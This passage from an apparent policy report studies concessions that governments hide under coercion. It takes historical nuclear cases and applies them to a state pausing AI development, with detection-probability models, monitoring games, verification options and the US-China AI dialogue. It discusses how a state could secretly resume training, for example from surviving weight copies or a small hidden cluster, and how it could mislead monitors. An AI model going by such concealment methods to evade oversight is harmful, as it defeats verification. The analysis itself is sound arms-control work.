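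Gaddafi complained in 2004 that the world had not really compensated Libya, and that other countries would not follow its example if this continued. He had received no security guarantees. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, which probably did more to discourage later concessions than the American display of his centrifuges.

### Taiwan stops twice

Taiwan never admitted that it had a nuclear weapons program, so it never presented a retreat to its public. In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan was running its nuclear program with a weapon option in mind and could build a device in about five years. The United States worried most about reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, because plutonium can fuel a bomb. It confronted Taiwan in secret in 1976, 1977 and 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

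The approach in 1976 led to a public statement. Taipei Times (2007) reported that after American officials said they had evidence of attempts to obtain reprocessing technology, Taiwan's cabinet declared that it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons or acquiring that technology. In September, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo pledged that Taiwan would do no reprocessing. Anyone who believed that Taiwan had never wanted a bomb would have heard a reassurance, with no sign that Taiwan had given anything up.

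Taiwan did not keep the pledge. In 1977 IAEA inspectors detected attempts to use spent fuel from the Taiwan Research Reactor outside the facility, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). In April that year American officials saw signs that Taiwan was taking them seriously, but they had to complain again in 1978. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) calls the campaign successful and mostly secret, but says that even these high-level approaches did not fully succeed.

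Taipei Times (1999) dates the real halt to more than ten years after Chiang's pledge, when Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant, defected. According to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Chang left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington used his intelligence to press Taiwan into shutting the program down. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. His successor had less invested in the program, and Taiwan closed the research reactor that year.

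Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence against China, so it had more to lose by cheating than almost any other target would. It cheated anyway, presumably because it also wanted a bomb to defend itself against China. Once Chang had provided the evidence, Taiwan's dependence helped Washington, because Taiwan could not risk refusing. Washington was also unusually well informed. The National Security Archive notes that foreign diplomats and members of Taiwan's own elite passed on intelligence about its nuclear plans. A rival coercing a closed government would probably have fewer such sources inside it.

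### Iraq destroys the evidence

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared some and hid the rest. That summer, as inspectors found more than it had expected, the government secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden. This met part of the demand, but Iraq excluded the inspectors and kept poor records because proving what it had destroyed would have exposed its earlier lie.

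In 1992 Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed missiles and chemical munitions, but until 1995 it continued to deny that it had made biological weapons. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), from 1991 to 2003 revealing more about past programs made the lifting of sanctions less likely, because each admission was evidence of earlier deceit, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Braut-Hegghammer adds that pervasive principal-agent problems made this worse, since the leaders could not rely on subordinates to follow orders. For instance, an official who had lied to inspectors on instructions might keep lying to protect himself after the instructions changed.

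A government known for concealment has a harder time convincing inspectors that it has destroyed its weapons, even if it is telling the truth, because a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Suppose inspectors think it equally likely that a government kept its weapons or destroyed them, and that each search has a 40 per cent chance of finding any weapons it kept. After three searches that find nothing, the chance that it still has weapons falls from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. If the government is known to be good at hiding things, so that each search has only a 10 per cent chance, the figure falls only to about 42 per cent.

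Scholars disagree about why Saddam Hussein did not give inspectors full access. Some think he wanted Iran to suspect that he still had banned weapons. Others think he blocked the most intrusive inspections because they would have exposed the security services that kept him alive. Either motive could have led him to withhold proof of disarmament even if Iraq had no banned weapons left. Some of his generals learned only a few months before the war that Iraq had none. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, and the American-led survey that followed concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

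The concession had lasted for twelve years, but it did Iraq no good because the governments applying the pressure did not believe in it. The usual worry about a hidden concession is that the target will quietly take it back. Iraq's case shows the opposite risk. A target that tells nobody, or tells the coercer without evidence, may be punished for refusing after it has already given up what the coercer demanded.

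### Iran's two halts in 2003

Iran made two concessions in the autumn of 2003, one in public and one in secret. Exiles had exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz the year before, IAEA inspectors were asking questions, and American troops had just occupied Iraq. In October, after talks with Britain, France and Germany, Iran announced that it had decided "voluntarily" to suspend uranium enrichment. At about the same time, it halted a coordinated effort to learn how to build a nuclear weapon. Iran had never admitted to this effort, and still denies it, so it did not have to explain why it stopped.

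American intelligence agencies made the secret halt public in a November 2007 estimate. They were highly confident that it had happened, and thought Iran had acted mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. In December 2015, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* found that Iran had carried out a range of relevant activities as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some afterwards. These activities had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills and capabilities. The IAEA had no credible indications of any such activity after 2009.

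The public suspension lasted less than three years. Iran openly restarted uranium conversion, which precedes enrichment, in August 2005 and enrichment in early 2006. Because it had always called the suspension voluntary, it could say it was breaking no obligation.

The secret halt seems to have lasted longer. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the program he suspended in 2003. Israel disputed this when it attacked Iran three months later. Nobody outside Iran could monitor the halt as inspectors had monitored the idle enrichment plant. Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and some analysts who studied the documents concluded that officials had planned in 2003 to continue parts of the work under civilian cover. If they are right, Iran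 reduced and scattered the program but kept much of its knowledge.

### Why some of the concessions lasted

The table sets out the five cases, leaving aside Iran's public suspension.

| Case | Pressure | What the public heard | What was physically given up | Who could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiters, 1963 | A public Soviet demand during a crisis | Modernization | All the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy | Anyone able to see the launch sites | They never returned |
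| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, the Iraq war, a seized cargo | A free choice | Nuclear equipment and declared chemical stocks | IAEA and OPCW inspectors | Nuclear work did not resume; some chemical shells stayed hidden until 2011 |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Secret American demands | That Taiwan wanted no bomb | Little; the reactor and the experts stayed | IAEA inspectors and American informants | Work resumed and stopped again in 1988 |
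| Iraq, 1991 | Open UN demands and sanctions | Nothing at the time | Most of the undeclared weapons | Nobody when it happened | Lasted, but was not believed |
| Iran, 2003 | Exposure, inspections, fear of attack | Nothing; Iran denied the work | Little that outsiders could confirm | Foreign intelligence, later the IAEA | Coordinated work stopped, but some activity continued |

A concession's visibility does not predict very well whether it will last. Iraq destroyed its weapons in secret and the concession lasted, while Iran suspended enrichment in front of inspectors and the suspension collapsed. Visibility did let other governments see whether a concession still held. They knew within days that Iran had resumed enrichment, but it took a war to establish that Iraq had kept no weapons.

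Physical removal or destruction has a better record. The Jupiters, the Libyan centrifuges and the weapons Iraq destroyed did not come back, whereas Taiwan kept its reactor and resumed its work. Iran kept its scientists and documents and continued part of its work. Removal may not have caused the difference, because governments are more willing to destroy things they no longer want. The Americans thought the Jupiters obsolete, and Libya could barely operate what it had bought, while Taiwan still had its reason for wanting a bomb. When a target dismantles something, the coercer cannot easily tell whether it has secured a lasting concession or the target has only discarded something it no longer wanted.

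The two explanations have different implications for AI. If removal is what matters, a coercer should demand something the target cannot quickly replace, even if the target still wants it. If the target's loss of interest is what matters, few concessions will last long from a government that still expects AI to decide the balance of power. A government that stops a training run but keeps its chips and researchers is closer to Taiwan in 1976 than to the United States in 1963, both in how quickly it could reverse the concession and in how much it still wants what it gave up.

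Inspection worked best on things governments had declared. In Libya, inspectors documented the nuclear removal thoroughly but missed the undeclared shells. In Taiwan, they found a violation within about a year of the pledge, but ending the program also took an informant and a patron with the power to insist. Taiwan cheated even though it depended on its coercer, while the United States kept its promise to remove the Jupiter missiles even though it did not depend on the Soviet Union. The United States had another reason to keep its word, since the Kennedys wanted to keep using the private channel to Moscow.

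Concessions lasted better when governments hid only the cause than when they hid the concession itself. Kennedy and Gaddafi could disguise their motives and still let the missiles and centrifuges be removed openly. Taiwan, Iraq and Iran hid the work, so they could not show that it had stopped without admitting that it had begun. Physical removal may explain the difference, since the two governments that hid only the cause also handed over or dismantled the most equipment in front of witnesses, and five cases are too few to separate the two effects.

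### What is missing from the record

None of these five is a clear case of sabotage followed by disguised compliance. The attacks in Syria and at Natanz were covert or unacknowledged, but historians have documented no concession after them. In the five cases, the leaders knew who was pressing them and broadly what would satisfy the other side, which had told them in a letter, a resolution or a meeting. The third premise therefore held in all five, but it is the premise that sabotage makes most doubtful.

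Much of the pressure was also public. Newspapers printed Khrushchev's demand over Turkey, and the sanctions on Libya and Iraq were public knowledge. Only Taiwan faced pressure that was mostly secret, and it came from a protector rather than a rival. Kennedy was also forcing a much larger public retreat on Khrushchev at the same time, so he was not simply a coerced leader who gave in.

A deeper problem with using history here is that a perfectly hidden concession leaves no case to study. If the target's public, its allies and later historians all accept the cover explanation, the episode is remembered as an ordinary change of policy. The five cases are known because the secrecy failed, often long afterwards. Soviet officials began to speak freely in the late 1980s, an engineer defected from Taiwan, foreign armies occupied Iraq, rebels opened Gaddafi's stores, and spies obtained Iranian documents.

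This can make hidden concessions look less durable than they are. Suppose governments make 100 hidden concessions and half of them last. If quarrels over reversals expose 60 per cent of the failures, but only 10 per cent of the successes ever become known, historians will find 30 failures and 5 successes. They will conclude that one hidden concession in seven lasts, when half do. The record can also make hidden concessions look more durable than they are, because a government that resumed its work without anyone noticing will appear to have complied, as Libya did with its chemical shells until 2011.

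Archives give an incomplete record of hidden concessions. Burr and Nuti found that many of the American documents were still classified sixty years after the Jupiter missiles left, and that officials had removed others from open files around 2001 and reclassified them. The text of the final agreement with Turkey has not been released. The United States has one of the more open governments, and the surviving participants had already admitted the secret. If a Chinese or Russian leader had yielded in a similar bargain, historians might never learn of it.

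## How an AI program could resume unnoticed, and what would make that harder

A government that stops a training run but keeps its chips, researchers and half-trained model can restart at any time, while one that tears down its data centre has to rebuild first. The government could describe either step, or several in between, as slowing down. Which step it takes strongly affects whether the concession lasts long enough to matter, as the fifth premise requires.

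### What takes a day to undo and what takes a year

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers save copies as they go, so after a pause they can load the latest one and continue. A government could delete every copy of the weights, but it could not prove that it had. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the leading openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

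The timing of the pause also matters. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A target that stops before it has a model able to do AI research gives up something substantial. If it stops afterwards, it can close its largest data centre and use the model to continue the research on a cluster small enough to hide.

Idle chips in a working data centre are also easy to restart. The site would use more power and give off more heat. A foreign intelligence service might notice this, but it would not know whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. Bringing back reassigned staff takes longer, perhaps weeks, because managers must reassemble the teams. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. That obstacle shrinks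 once AI systems do most of the research.

Chips that the target has exported or destroyed take even longer to replace, because very few factories make them. China would probably find them harder to replace than the United States would. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. If China gave up chips, the concession would therefore last longer than an American one, and China would be less willing to make it.

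According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. The other times in the table are rough judgements, and each row assumes that the target has kept everything else it needs.

| Concession | Time to undo | What outsiders might notice |
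|---|---|---|
| Deleted weights | Minutes, if a copy survives | Nothing |
| A paused training run | Hours or days | A rise in power use |
| Idle chips | Hours or days | More power and heat, but not what the chips are doing |
| Reassigned staff | Weeks | Well-known researchers changing jobs or no longer publishing |
| Chips exported or destroyed | Months | New orders and deliveries, unless smugglers supply them |
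| A dismantled data centre | 4 to 12 months | Construction and new power lines |

A target can also make a concession look bigger than it is. If it demolishes a data centre after moving the chips to another site, it has lost little more than the building.

### Why a secret promise is easier to break

Finke considers agreements in which no government can switch off another's hardware, and expects governments to keep such agreements mainly to protect their reputations. Breaking a secret promise would do little harm to a government's reputation, because few governments besides the coercer know of the promise, and the coercer cannot complain publicly without explaining how it obtained it.

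No outside inspectors are watching, since the target has not admitted that there is anything to inspect. Its staff are still employed, and many of them want to get back to work. Whether they question an order to restart depends on why their leaders said the run stopped. Engineers who believe that a cooling fault stopped it will expect to restart it once they have repaired the cooling. If the leaders said the system was dangerous, some engineers will ask what has made it safe. A technical fault may be easier to believe, but it justifies the pause only until it is repaired.

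A change of government can also end a promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a government's aims change when new people take office or current officials change their minds, which they call type shift. They do not discuss states under coercion, but keeping a coerced promise secret would make the problem worse. A new president may never have heard of the promise. If he has, and he belongs to another party, he may want to publish it as proof that his predecessor surrendered.

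The coercer can respond to all this by quietly sabotaging the program again. The target's leaders know the coercer has done so before, and it needs nobody's permission. But the target has had the whole pause to find out how the coercer got in, and if the program resumes at a new site, the coercer has to find that site before attacking it.

The safety explanation also offers some protection against resumption. A president who told the country that a system was too dangerous to build must explain what has changed before openly building it. Finding an explanation may not take long, since the AI companies that paused in 2026 and restarted within weeks could point to new safeguards.

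### The odds of catching secret work

If the coercer has a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering secret work, the probability that the work stays undiscovered for seven months is $0.8^7$, or about 21 per cent. If the monthly chance is 5 per cent, that probability rises to $0.95^7$, or about 70 per cent.

Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of the nearest Chinese ones, which makes seven months a useful period to test. If the United States had coerced China and then paused its own AI development, seven months of secret work at the old pace would let China catch up. If the United States continued, the same work would only keep China from falling further behind. If China had coerced the United States and both had agreed to pause, seven months of secret American work would double the American lead.

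Secret work would probably go more slowly than open work. At half speed, the target would need 14 months to make seven months' progress, and its chance of staying hidden would fall to about 4 per cent at the higher rate of detection and 49 per cent at the lower one. But the coercer also needs time to respond. If it takes two months to confirm a discovery and break into the new site, and the target works at full speed, the coercer has to discover the work by the end of the fifth month. The chance that it misses that deadline is 33 per cent at the higher rate and 77 per cent at the lower one.

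An average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose the coercer thinks the target is equally likely to hide secret work badly, with a 35 per cent chance of detection each month, or well, with a 5 per cent chance. The average is 20 per cent, and a constant rate of 20 per cent would give the work a 21 per cent chance of surviving seven months undetected. The correct figure is 37 per cent, because a target that hides its work well in the first month will probably do so in the seventh.

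The coercer could catch more cheating by acting on weaker evidence, but it would also accuse more governments that had complied. If a compliant government triggers a false alarm in 2 per cent of months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 22 per cent. If it does so in 5 per cent of months, the chance is 46 per cent.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM, gives reasons to expect governments both to miss a rival's progress and to overestimate it. Chips and data centres are easier to observe than new algorithms, which may matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. A government that saw its rival stockpiling chips might also mistake a commercial cloud service for a race to superintelligence. The critique also warns that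 a state might spread false information to make its program look less advanced. A coercer therefore has to consider that its target's announcement of a safety pause may be false, even if it demanded the pause.

### An agreement that runs out of time

During a long pause, secret work can become more dangerous even if the coercer watches just as closely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an open agreement to pause AI development between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas, which supply 81 per cent of its progress at the start. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to absorb as it closes the gap, so it needs twelve months to catch up.

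Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their models for 36 months but continue safety research and keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that cheats late in the pause starts from the same point as one that cheats early, but its research goes faster.

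| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a game in which each country compares cheating with complying. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other finds out too late, and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and the race resumes. If $q$ is the chance of discovery in time, a cheat expects $3.2(1-q) + 1.0q$. Complying is at least as good if

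$$q \geq \frac{3.2 - 2.5}{3.2 - 1.0} \approx 0.32.$$

So the monitors can miss two cheats in three and still deter cheating. But they need that 32 per cent chance of detecting a cheat before the follower catches up, so they have to search harder if the follower can catch up faster.

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 less 1.0), so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys about 0.056 detections per month, and at that rate a 32 per cent chance of detection takes 6.89 months to reach. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. From then on, the countries could still deter cheating by spending more on monitoring, but they would rather race.

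The date is sensitive to the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If each side needs two months to restart its own program after discovering that the other has cheated, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries commit to doing the same safety research and letting each other verify it, that extends the agreement to month 25.5. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

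Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and says that some of the values behind them are not based on evidence, so the closeness of 6.89 months to the American lead is a coincidence. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the same model a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first. When Gan replaces the game's milder risks with the 80 per cent chance of catastrophe that the underlying scenario gives to an all-out race, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter anyone. A threat to resume sabotage may be easier to believe, because the coercer would not have to build anything dangerous.

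### A partner who did not want the agreement

Both countries in Gan's game are better off with the pause, whereas a coerced target pauses only to avoid further damage. This report extends the game to the coerced case by cutting the target's payoff for complying from 2.5 to 1.5 and leaving the other payoffs unchanged. The coercer would then need a 77 per cent chance of discovering cheating in time, or about 19 per cent a month over seven months, compared with about 5 per cent a month for a willing partner. So spying that was just good enough to support a friendly agreement would do little to restrain a government that had yielded under pressure.

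The coercer could make up for poor detection with heavier punishment. If the target expected to end up with 0 instead of 1.0 when caught, a monthly detection chance of about 10 per cent would be enough to deter it. But a heavier attack is harder to deny, and if it exposed the earlier sabotage, the target would lose the cover that had allowed it to yield.

The coercer has an advantage over the countries in the game because it can pay for the spying itself, without the target agreeing to the cost. But the growth of computing power is still a problem. A target that pauses training but keeps buying chips can break its promise more quickly each month, so a coercer that wants a lasting concession should also ask for a limit on chips.

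### Promises that cost something

Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and so prove little. They consider four kinds of cost that might make an assurance more believable, using a classification by Kai Quek:

- A government ties its hands if it arranges to suffer later for breaking its word, usually by giving it in public.
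- It pays a sunk cost now, whatever it does afterwards.
- It pays an installment cost later, again whatever it does.
- It pays a reducible cost now and recovers some of it by keeping its word.

Patell and Guest think sunk and installment costs do little to distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones. A government that secretly means to exploit its AI has even more to gain from avoiding an attack, so it would pay these costs too. Similarly, a target that plans to resume in secret also wants the sabotage to stop, so its willingness to write off a half-built data centre is weak evidence of its intentions. The loss still gives the coercer some reassurance, because the target would have less computing capacity if it did resume.

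Tying hands works only if the audience would object to a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. A cover explanation could make a concession more durable, because a president who announces a safety pause makes the promise to his own voters. Even if they would forgive him for deceiving a rival, they may not forgive him for exposing them to a system he had called dangerous.

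Patell and Guest suggest escrow as a way to create reducible costs. A state deposits assets and loses them if it breaks its commitment. They admit that governments have hardly ever tried this. A target could deposit chips or money in a neutral country, but its finance ministry would have to explain the deposit.

They also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make the feared action extremely difficult or impossible. Their main examples are AI systems that lack certain dangerous capabilities or reliably refuse to use them. Rivals would need to know that the systems they have heard of comply and that there are no others. Dismantling a data centre is a cruder guarantee of this kind, and the coercer would still be unsure what exists elsewhere.

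### A moratorium with rules

An announced safety moratorium reveals the least about the coercion, because governments might want one anyway. The target could also back the announcement with law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs using more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. A target could put the same limits into its domestic law.

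The law could also require notice before training resumes. Finke recommends four months' notice for a state leaving an international agreement, partly because someone has already built a frontier data centre that quickly. A similar domestic rule would not have to mention the coercer to give it time to respond. If a moratorium has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse may spend the time preparing to restart at full speed.

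Protection for whistleblowers would also help the coercer. An engineer who reported an illegal training run would expose the reversal even without knowing about the sabotage. But a government that intends to cheat could exempt its military laboratories, and if it did so just after announcing the moratorium, the coercer would have good reason to worry.

*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) gives a reason to take an outward show of restraint seriously even without inspectors. A state that secretly pursues a hostile policy has to monitor its own officials and restrict what they tell each other, which makes the policy less effective. Where secrets are hard to keep, a state that shows no sign of hostility is therefore more likely to be sincere. The paper illustrates this with Germany's behaviour in the July Crisis before the First World War. By extension, a secret AI program would lose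 time if its teams could not share results, and a pause would be more reassuring in a country where engineers talk freely.

This reassurance can hold even if the target conceals the coercion and so shows that it can keep a secret. A few leaders and intelligence officers may be able to hide why a program stopped, but hiding the program itself would involve many engineers, suppliers and power companies. It is more worrying if the target hides the fact that the program stopped. If the published schedule and budget still describe the program as running, the coercer cannot treat the absence of a visible program as a good sign, and many of the people who could expose a restart don't know that anything ended.

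### Limits on both sides

If both countries accept the same limits, the target can present its concession as half of a bargain. It can also let inspectors in without embarrassment, because they are visiting the other country too. Scher and colleagues propose that governments move AI chips into monitored sites and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips elsewhere (about $500,000 worth in 2025). At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through supply records, power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand when they suspect a site.

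Reciprocal limits with inspections would deal with hidden programs much better than a moratorium would, and neither government would have to admit that one coerced the other. The coercer would have to give up a good deal, since it would also have to limit its own program and open its own data centres. A coercer that attacked to get ahead would refuse, while one that mainly feared being overtaken might accept, and would probably have been willing to negotiate before it sabotaged anything.

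The timing could still reveal that the target is yielding to coercion. If its training runs fail all spring and it proposes equal limits in June, observers may guess why, particularly if it rejected the same proposal in January. A smaller reciprocal step, such as a joint ceiling on one kind of research, would attract less attention but be harder to check than a limit on chips.

### Inspections nobody hears about

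A target might let the coercer check privately that its chips are idle. Barnett describes a last resort in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A small team might inspect a single site in secret by posing as insurance assessors or visiting scientists. But the staff would see strangers examining machines that had recently failed, and some would realize that the visitors were inspectors.

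Sharing records would be less conspicuous. Barnett suggests that satellite images, analysis of power supplies and supply-chain paperwork could partly replace visits to sensitive sites. A target could privately hand over electricity readings and delivery notes, and the coercer could compare them with its own satellite images and spies' reports. These checks would not rule out an undeclared site. Challenge inspections might find one, but a government could hardly keep them secret if foreign inspectors could enter any building they chose.

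The inspectors would also come from the state that had sabotaged the program. Anything they learned about the cooling, the network and the guards would help that state if it decided to strike again. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up and leaves out this kind of danger. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that it is a main reason why arms control is rare. Inspectors from a neutral country would reduce the danger, but more people would then know the secret.

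### Moving the hardware out of reach

Physical removal had the best record in the historical cases, and for AI it would mean getting rid of chips. Selling them is easier to explain than destroying them, because a government can say that it overbuilt and wants to recover some of the money. But the seller could keep using the chips by renting them back over the internet. The Straits Times notes that new American restrictions in November 2026 covered overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A coercer would need similar limits on any chips its target sold, but requiring buyers to promise never to rent them back to the seller would make the buyers wonder about the reason.

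Removing chips also loses its effect if the target keeps buying more. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a government that gives up half its chips is back where it started after six months. Giving up three-quarters sets it back a year. A year would still meet Delaney's threshold of a six-month delay, but a longer delay requires a limit on new chips.

The United States removed its Jupiter missiles under the pretext of modernization, but that excuse works badly for chips, because replacing them with newer ones would give the target more computing power. High costs or a shortage of electricity would be a better explanation. Both are common, and a government can cite either without saying when it will buy chips again. But a government that claimed to be short of electricity would be free to resume its program as soon as it built a power station.

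### Whether the US-China dialogue could help

China and the United States already have official talks in which they could exchange assurances. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported two days later that the White House expected a meeting by November. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the two sides had also agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

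Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent jointly led the first meeting, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, and the governments set the next for 27 November. Before a November visit to China, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. His list did not include limits on the size of either country's program.

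Even so, the agenda could be useful to a coerced government. Experts who compare methods of testing models have an ordinary reason to visit each other's laboratories, and they could also use such a visit as a quiet inspection. The incident channel would let a target report a failed training run to the government it suspected, and that government could reply without either side making a public accusation. Because the meetings are supposed to be regular, another one would not suggest a crisis. Patell and Guest think continuing talks can help with changes of government, since each meeting gives officials a chance to renew an assurance and see whether the other side's aims have changed.

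The participants may not be discreet enough, though. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The public learned of it because Bessent described it on CNBC as one of the trip's main achievements. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the need for at least minimal safeguards, according to Realitatea's Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. When asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

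Publicising the two understandings did no harm because neither embarrassed Xi. A Chinese promise to shrink an AI program under pressure would embarrass him, so Beijing would have to trust the same American officials not to mention it on television.
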